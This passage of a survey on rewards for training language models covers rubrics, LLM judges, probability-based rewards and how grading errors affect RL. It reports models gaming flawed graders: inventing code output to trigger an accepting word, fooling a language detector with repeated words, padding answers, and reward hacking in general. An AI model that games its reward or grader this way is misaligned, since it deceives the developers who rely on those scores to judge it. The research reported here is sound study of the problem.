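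Once trained, a reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read, but training it takes a lot of data. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data of one strong open model, Skywork-Reward-V2, at 26 million pairs. Reward models also tend to pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Because the output is a single number, a developer can't see which features of an answer led to the score.

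### Language models as judges

A developer can skip the comparisons and prompt an existing language model to grade. This judge can either score a single answer or choose between two. Scores from 1 to 10 are rescaled by the developer to between 0 and 1. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Jia and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts conflict. The approach relies on work being easier to judge than to produce, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls the generation-verification gap.

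*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brings together results that allow a comparison of reward models and judges. Each run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The starting model averaged 41.0 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests. The average rose to 47.9 when a Skywork reward model ranked the pairs, but fell to 39.4 when the ranking came from a language model that was prompted to judge and not trained for it. The reward model's gain did not extend to IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. The score there fell slightly from 77.3, to 76.0 with the reward model and 75.2 with the prompted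 model.

Judging an answer is easier when there is a correct one to compare it with. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters compared free-form answers with reference answers and gave partial credit according to its confidence. A policy of the same size trained on these rewards outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger, by 8.6%. This extends RLVR to questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, but each question still has an answer key.

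### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with many small ones, one for each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education.

Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into rewards for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. For each prompt, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a smaller model (GPT-4o mini) graded them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes

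reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. RLVR is a special case of the explicit formula, with a single criterion ("the answer is correct") that a program can check.

#### One rubric worked by hand

Suppose someone asks a model what to do about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria:

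- The answer tells the person to call emergency services (5 points).
- It lists the symptoms that make the situation urgent (3 points).
- It asks what medication the person takes (2 points).
- It states a firm diagnosis (−4 points, because this is a fault).

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, scores an answer by adding points for the criteria it meets, subtracting points for faults, and dividing by the total of the positive weights. For example, one answer earns 5 points for telling the person to call and 3 for listing the symptoms, misses 2 by not asking about medication, and loses 4 for stating a diagnosis. Its score is (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.40.

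Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each pitfall positively, so the last criterion becomes "avoids stating a firm diagnosis" and is worth 4 points when met. The same answer now scores (5 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 8/14, or 0.57.

The two scores look quite different, but for this rubric the second is always a fixed function of the first:

second score = (10 × first score + 4) ÷ 14

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added 4/14, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor 10/14. Take a group of four answers, with the one above as answer A:

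| Answer | Points earned | Fault | HealthBench rule | Rule crediting faults avoided | Advantage under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| B | 5 + 3 + 2 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| C | 5 | No | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.13 |
| D | 3 | Yes | −0.10 | 0.21 | −1.41 |

Training under either rule therefore changes the model in exactly the same way. GRPO needs a consistent ranking of the answers to one prompt, with sensible gaps between their scores, but it doesn't need a common scale across prompts, so nobody has to decide whether a 0.6 for medical advice is as good as a 0.6 for a short story. This makes consistent reward much easier to supply. It also suits reward models, whose training data determines only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

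The equivalence fails if a developer rounds negative scores up to zero, because answer D then gets 0 instead of −0.10 under the HealthBench rule and the advantages no longer match. It also fails if the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do. The second rule then gives updates 10/14 as large as the first rule's for this prompt. This ratio depends on the prompt's weights, so the choice of rule would affect how much each prompt counts in training.

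#### What rubric rewards achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to compare rubric rewards with a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version of the rubric reward did best, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

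The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers, and the benchmark itself uses rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence because its questions are multiple choice.

A further experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that Gunjal and colleagues held back from training, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

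| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric without a reference answer added about 8 points, roughly as much as a reference answer without a rubric. This result matters most for tasks with no answer key, because it shows that a model's own list of criteria can improve training. The model scored only 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers, so it also learned something from the rewards that it did not learn from imitation.

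#### When points should not add up

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting minor criteria. To address this in questions about images, charts and documents, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the entire reward to zero if an answer fails any criterion marked essential. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in an image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. A judge grades only the criteria that need interpretation.

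With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles text and images, this raised the average over 15 benchmarks by up to 4.7 points. Ordinary RLVR on the same data produced most of that gain, and the rubric method beat it by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The tasks already had checkable final answers, so the experiment mainly shows that rubrics can add detail to RLVR. It is weaker evidence about tasks where nothing can be checked.

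### Choosing the criteria after seeing the answers

A rubric written in advance may leave out whatever distinguishes two good answers. The Open Rubric System, from a team at Alibaba, therefore writes new criteria for every comparison. Developers supply a "meta-rubric", a guideline on which qualities matter and which failures are unacceptable. An unmodified language model lists the differences between two answers and uses the guideline to write weighted criteria about them. It then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average.

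Suppose the criteria are accuracy, clarity and originality, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first answer scores +1, −2 and +2. Its overall score is (5 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = +0.3, a slight preference for the first answer. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. It then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit.

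This method needs far fewer human judgements than a reward model. Jia and colleagues refined the general meta-rubric with an automatic search, keeping the edits that best matched about 2,000 human preferences. On four benchmarks of how well graders agree with known preferences or correct answers, the rubric system averaged 89.4 and the best open reward model 84.3, but the rubric system had the advantage of a much larger model as its judge. When both used Qwen3-8B, the rubric system scored 82.6 without any training as a judge, and the reward model scored 77.6.

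Jia and colleagues then trained one of their company's own models with each grader, keeping everything else the same. The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with the meta-rubric applied to one answer at a time, and 71.3 with the full pairwise system. Nearly three quarters of the full system's gain over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score there rose from 43.8 to 54.4, while the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. These results provide little direct evidence about the quality of long open-ended work.

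### Training the judge

Developers can also train graders with RL. If the better of two answers is already known, a grader's choice between them can be verified, even when writing a good answer is not a verifiable task. Developers can then reward the grader with 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues use human preferences as the known verdicts. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two answers. They take turns training, each staying fixed while the other learns, and each gets its main reward when the judge's choice matches the human preference. The judge trains first because an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer a noisy signal. Training the rubric writer first lowered average accuracy on benchmarks for judges from 74.8 to 72.4. An earlier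 system with the same two parts, which learned only by imitating examples, scored 70.1.

One test case shows how a rubric can help a judge choose between answers. The prompt defines war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One existing judge preferred an answer about armed conflict, and another reached no decision. Rubric-ARM wrote a rule that the answer must directly address thumb wars, and it chose correctly.

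In the same DPO comparison as the Skywork model and the prompted judge, Rubric-ARM raised the average on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval from 41.0 to 51.7 and the IFEval score from 77.3 to 80.4. When Xu and colleagues also used it as the reward for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score on tests of instruction following and everyday requests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for RM-R1, another judge that reasons before it decides. The gain over other rubric methods was much smaller on a creative writing benchmark, where repeated rounds of DPO with Rubric-ARM reached 39.3, against 38.8 for Rubrics as Rewards.

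Judges can also learn from tasks with objective answers. For example, a developer can show a judge one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and reward it for picking the correct one. *OpenReward* (2025) describes two earlier judges trained with verifiable rewards, JudgeLRM and J1. J1's training also used open-ended prompts that had been turned into judging tasks with known verdicts.

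Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) build a full training method, RLLM, on this idea in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. A language model first learns to judge through RL on verifiable tasks, practising on answers from the policy it will later grade. It then compares several of the policy's answers at a time, reasoning before it decides, and its verdicts become the policy's rewards. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, RLLM outperformed both RLHF with a conventional reward model and RLVR with rule-based checks. The tests covered mathematics and physics problems as well as instruction following with no answer key. Training the judge this way also gave better results than prompting a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge.

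RLLM weakens the argument against today's methods in a way that the five premises don't cover. Premise 4 is about whether a policy's skill at mathematics carries over to open-ended work. In RLLM, the judge's skill carries over instead, and the policy then trains directly on the open-ended task. The instruction-following result suggests that some transfer of this kind occurs, though instruction following is among the easier things to judge.

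### Replacing the grader with the probability of a reference answer

Another group of methods uses no grader. The model writes its reasoning, and the training program replaces the model's final answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method derived directly from RLVR that rewards reasoning by the probability that the model will then write the correct answer. Suppose exactly one answer is correct, and after a certain piece of reasoning the model writes it 30% of the time. Under RLVR, that reasoning gets a reward of 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. Both methods have the same goal, but VeriFree's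 reward has less random variation.

VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, weighted by the same probability. If the model reasons that seven apples are left when the correct number is six, it gives "six" a low probability, so this part of the training has little effect. With a fixed weight, the model would learn to write "six" even after reasoning that leads to seven.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with RL that used a separate language model to check answers against the reference. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas, rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the checking model. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, it rose from 31.0% to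 38.0% with VeriFree and to 37.1% with the checking model. The tests include law and business, but answering a multiple-choice question about law is very different from arguing a case.

A single word can sharply change the probability of a long answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer whose token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first were 0.05 instead, perhaps because of a synonym, the product of the three would be five times as large, while their mean would only rise from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the mean. It also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, so that the model earns no reward for answers it would have guessed anyway.

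Qwen2.5-7B, trained with RLPR on 77,000 prompts outside mathematics, averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks of general and mathematical reasoning. RLVR with fixed rules averaged 52.6, and General Reasoner, which uses a specially trained checking model, averaged 52.0. VeriFree averaged 49.4 here, although it had matched or beaten a checking model in its own experiments with Qwen3, so the ranking evidently depends on the model and the set-up. RLPR also beat RLVR on Llama 3.1 8B, by 42.3 to 38.5, and on Gemma 2 2B, by 26.0 to 25.3.

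#### From short answers to proofs

JEPO, the method in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to long answers, using the logarithm of the reference answer's probability as the reward. It aims to raise the answer's probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might write, but the logarithm of that average is hard to estimate from samples. JEPO instead maximises the average of the logarithms, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average. For two pieces of reasoning that give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.20. Averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm narrows this gap and worked better in practice.

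Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on Llama 3.1 models with three kinds of data:

- On MATH, a set of problems with short answers, it roughly matched RL with an automatic checker, and at 70 billion parameters it did slightly better.
- On Numina, where the checker couldn't verify at least 40% of the answers, it did slightly better than RL with the checker once a language model helped to grade the test.
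- On a set of mathematical proofs, it made the reference proofs more probable than ordinary training on the same proofs did.

The result for proofs is the most relevant to open-ended work but also the weakest. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the model's own proofs were correct, because even leading models at the time graded proofs unreliably. Most of the improvement also depended on training the model to reproduce the reference proof, and progress stalled at a worse level when they removed that training. A model that assigns a higher probability to the reference proof may have become better at proving theorems, or only more familiar with how such proofs are written.

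All three methods need a reference answer for every training prompt, so they extend RL only to questions in fields like chemistry, economics or law that have known answers but no simple program to check them. A reference is also less informative when many different answers would be good. If a developer used one successful legal brief as the reference, the reward would measure how well the model's reasoning prepared it to write that brief, and a better brief with a different argument would earn nothing extra.

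### Tasks that no method yet covers

Together, these methods can supply reward for a single answer when people can recognise a good one or describe what it should contain, as they can for much writing, advice and explanation. The graders can still be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit them, but a shortage of scores is no longer the main obstacle for such tasks. Premise 3 is too strong if it covers these tasks.

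These methods do not yet work for other open-ended tasks. When a research director chooses a topic, experts can check that the proposal is clear and considers the alternatives, but they often can't tell which of two good proposals will lead to a discovery. A rubric they write, or a judge trained on their preferences, has the same limitation. Highly original work has no reference answer, and criteria drawn from past successes may penalise what is new. The right way for a manager to handle a team conflict can depend on facts about the people involved that no grader has.

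These experiments also covered only short attempts. Zhou and colleagues capped each attempt at 3,000 tokens, a few pages of text including the reasoning, and RLPR and Rubrics as Rewards used similar limits. Running a business involves thousands of connected decisions, and none of these experiments shows that a judge could score such a sequence or work out which decisions deserved the credit.

Even the medical results don't measure the outcome that matters, which is patients' health. HealthBench scores what a model writes to a patient against what physicians think it should write. To reward improvements in health, a developer would have to follow patients after the conversation, or learn in some other way from what happens once a model is in use.

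## Grading errors and how much they harm training

Under premise 2, RL improves a skill only where the reward for it is consistent. Even the automatic checkers used in mathematics are far from perfectly consistent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors and reports that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that matched the reference answer but were written differently. Models have learned a great deal of mathematics from checkers like these, so RL can tolerate some errors.

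How much a grading error harms training depends on what causes it. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, as when a tired marker occasionally ticks the wrong box, while systematic errors depend on something else about the answer, such as its format or opening words. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

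### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a pass/fail grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability m (the false-negative rate). Let r be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer then earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − m, which one formula covers:

expected reward = f + (1 − f − m) × r

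If a grader passes a fraction f of wrong answers and fails a fraction m of right ones, the expected reward is f plus the true reward (1 for right, 0 for wrong) multiplied by 1 − f − m. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant f. As long as f + m is below 1, right answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, and errors only shrink the gap between them. At exactly 1, the grades carry no information about correctness, and above 1, training favours wrong answers.

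In the earlier group of eight answers, two are right. With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, and the group mean is 0.375. Right answers are therefore 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect grader, they would be 0.75 above and 0.25 below, so the grading errors shrink both differences to 0.7 times their size. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this factor but not its sign.

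A single group can still mislead the model, because a wrong answer may pass while a right one fails. These chance errors cancel out only over many attempts. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal grows roughly with 1 ÷ (1 − f − m)². When 1 − f − m is 0.7, training needs about twice as many attempts. At 0.5 it needs four times as many, and at 0.1 a hundred times as many.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on Python programming. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

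| False-positive rate f | False-negative rate m | 1 − f − m | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the formula predicts. The two rows at 0.3 also show that false positives did more harm than false negatives here. One likely reason is that most early attempts were wrong. With f = 0.7, more than four in five of the answers rewarded at the start would have been wrong, while with m = 0.7 every rewarded answer was right.

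Rad and colleagues conclude from their theory that random grading errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. Their training runs were too short to confirm this, since the runs with noisy grading were still behind when training stopped. The theory also leaves out GRPO's usual drift penalty. When the penalty is included, their equations predict that noise permanently lowers the final accuracy.

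Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the rewards for 40% of training questions were flipped, and 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30% noise, although the formula gives a factor of 0.4 at that level and predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that hit a whole group and errors that hit one answer

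Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both the rate and the pattern of errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, an error flipped every test result for a whole group of answers at once, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, the same factor as in the formula when f and m both equal p.

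Late in training, the clean run scored 0.890. Noisy runs with error rates up to 20% stayed within 1 percentage point of that score, and those at 30% lost 2.0 points, but those at 40% and above dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few test problems. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

At the same error rate, flipping the grades of individual answers did more damage than flipping the grades of whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score fell from 0.900 with clean training to 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with individual flips. Group-level noise leaves the order of answers within each group either intact or exactly reversed, while individual flips scramble it. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

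Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect code. The experiment can't isolate the cause, but the result looks much worse than the effect of moderate random error.

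### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a grader is impressed by confident writing, and accepts answers at these rates:

| Kind of answer | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 |
| Wrong, in a confident style | 0.9 |
| Wrong, in a plain style | 0.1 |

If 5% of the wrong answers are confident at the start, the average false-positive rate f is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The false-negative rate m is 0.2, so 1 − f − m is 0.66 and the grader looks good. But confident wrong answers earn the highest reward, so training makes them more common. Once all wrong answers are confident, f is 0.9 and 1 − f − m is −0.1, even though the grader hasn't changed.

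Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and altered a perfect checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with the unaltered checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

The results differed because each word went with a different way of answering. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. But once almost every answer contains the word, almost every answer passes, so the advantages shrink to zero and learning stops. To use the word "python", the models wrote code that was never run and made up its output, so training rewarded a method that gave wrong answers.

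Egashira and colleagues predicted the outcome by averaging the true advantage of the answers containing a given phrase. When a phrase was common at the start, training tended to collapse if answers containing it were generally worse than average, and to stall below the clean result if they were generally better. A rare phrase associated with bad answers usually disappeared before doing harm.

The overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm to training. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the correct number. Accepting near misses only above or only below that number did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors. Systematic rejections were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector with repeated words.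 Both then learned arithmetic.

These are simplified errors in a toy task, chosen so that the experimenters always knew the right answer. In practice, a developer sees only the grader's verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts. It proposes auditing some answers with a separate source of truth. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that using a perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to rescue most stalled runs, while preventing a collapse required using it at one step in two.

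### How often graders disagree

Graders of open-ended work often disagree, even when a rubric breaks the work into narrow questions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three leading models of the time judged whether answers to medical questions met 454 rubric criteria. All three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 84.4% (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 90.8% (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model marked about 40% of the criteria as met, so two models guessing at that rate would have agreed about 52% of the time.

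Some judges also give different verdicts when they grade the same answer again. On a self-consistency scale where 100% means the same verdict every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.8% and the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 96.3%, while GPT oss 20B scored 75.3% and Kimi K2.5 70.9%.

Harder criteria produce larger gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, in which balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 84.8% (guessing scores 50%). Language models that grade answers also tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which makes 1 − f − m about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which makes it 0.90.

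People also make mistakes in the material that graders rely on. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems and wrong labels on about 20% of the steps in PRM800K, a collection of marked mathematical reasoning. To check the reference judges, two rubric experts reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, though a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

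Disagreement between repeated gradings does less harm than errors that many judges share, because it behaves like random error and averages out. Judges also tend to favour an answer for its position, but developers can manage this by shuffling the order. The advantage of going first then has nothing to do with what the model wrote, so the model can't learn to exploit it. Shared errors are worse because adding judges doesn't remove them. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

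### Cheap graders for medicine, law and finance

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, from September 2026, is the most direct test of how good a grader must be for open-ended work. All four of its authors are affiliated with Handshake AI, a commercial company. They used more than 11,000 hours on H100 chips to train small Qwen3 models with different graders and compare the results. The study used medical tasks from HealthBench and legal and financial tasks from PRBench, a similar benchmark with rubrics written by professionals.

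Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models and picked 12 to use as graders in training. They trained with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt, and the grader marked up to three criteria at a time with little reasoning. To score the trained models, they averaged the marks of three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which marked one criterion at a time with more reasoning. Using judges from three companies reduced the influence of any one model's biases. They did not train with the reference judges because it would have cost too much.

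A selection of the results on the hard HealthBench tasks shows how loosely a grader's agreement with the references predicted the outcome:

| Grader used in training | Agreement with references | Score of Qwen3 8B | Score of Qwen3 4B | Score of Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
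| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B agreed with the references less often than GPT oss 20B did, but it trained better models at every size. Qwen3 Next 80B was wrong far more often than either, but training with it still nearly doubled the 8B model's score. Very weak graders harmed training. LFM2 24B, which agreed with the references barely more often than a coin toss would, pushed the two smaller models below their starting scores, and the smallest model ended up writing answers about one token long.

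When Qwen3 8B graded its own answers, its score fell from 0.16 to 0.08, although it agreed with the references 77% of the time. The 4B and 1.7B models also got worse with Qwen3 8B as their grader, so a model's leniency toward its own answers can't be the whole explanation. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause.

They highlight two cheap options. The balanced one, Gemma 4 26B, captured 95% of the available gain, meaning the improvement from no training to training with the best grader tested. Its grading cost 98.8% less than the reference judges'. On a medical sample, it cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because its tokens are cheaper. The other option was the cheapest grader that agreed with the reference judges at least 80% of the time. It cut grading costs by 99.7% and captured 82% of the gain on average, but only 46% on the full mix of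 medical tasks.

The savings apply only to grading, which is one part of the cost of training. Plesner and colleagues picked the balanced option after seeing the results, so a developer starting a new project couldn't know in advance which cheap grader would do as well. They trained no models with the reference judges, so a much better grader might have produced a much better model. They also acknowledge that they tested only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with one training method and no controlled repeats.

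The final scores are the largest uncertainty because language models assigned both them and the training rewards, as in the earlier rubric experiment on HealthBench. These models may all overrate long answers, for example. On the legal and financial tasks, average answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. Plesner and colleagues say they can't distinguish useful detail from padding, and they ran no dedicated test for exploitable biases. Their results are good evidence that cheap graders can replace expensive ones, but weaker evidence that either kind makes a model better at law or medicine.

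### Improvement under random reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report results in *Spurious Rewards* that challenge premise 2. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards. The formula predicts no learning from random rewards, because f = m = 0.5. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong solution raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

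The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse. Coin-toss verdicts added only 0.6 points in the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, which used another Qwen model.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping bias, a side effect of GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. This bias makes already likely behaviour more likely, even when the reward is meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and random reward raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. If those two rates stayed fixed, a model that always used code would reach 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code can therefore explain only about half of the improvement, unless training also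 raised the accuracy of each kind of answer.

Another explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is memorisation of test problems that had leaked into the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This fits Shao and colleagues' own results on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than the correct ones changed the AIME score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

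*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It finds that the clipping bias alone is too small for a model to learn anything from, and that clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied. It reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that strong models can benefit without having memorised the test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

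Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved. Whichever explanation is right, random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. The finding is therefore a weak counterexample to premise 2. It is also a strong reason to be careful with other evidence that RL tolerates bad reward. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

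### How much consistency training needs

Premise 2 is false if it means that graders must rarely make mistakes. A grader can be wrong about a fifth of the answers, or contradict itself from one day to the next, and still train a model well. RL requires better answers to score higher on average than worse ones, among all the kinds of answer the model could learn to write. The evidence supports this weaker version of the premise.

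This makes reliability less important than it first appears. Two lawyers who often disagree about briefs, for unrelated reasons, could together grade better than two who always agree because both overrate confident prose. Random disagreement means that training requires more attempts. That is practical for essays and advice, which a model can write by the thousand, but it could be prohibitive if each attempt took a year.

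No single error rate separates adequate graders from inadequate ones. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally often, yet training with one doubled a model's score and training with the other halved it. To find out which kind they have, developers need to check the trained model's answers against something more trustworthy than the grader. They can usually do this in mathematics, but for much open-ended work they have only other graders, which may share the same weaknesses. The case against today's methods therefore has to depend on premise 3.

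## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect reward

Before training, a developer can test a grader only on answers that already exist, which usually come from the starting model. RL then makes some kinds of answers far more common and produces new kinds that the grader was never tested on, so the grader can become less accurate during training, as in the earlier example of confident wrong answers.

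RL researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the true reward, which is the quality the developer wants. In reward hacking, the proxy rises while the true reward stays flat or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. The definition does not require the correlation to hold once the model behaves differently.

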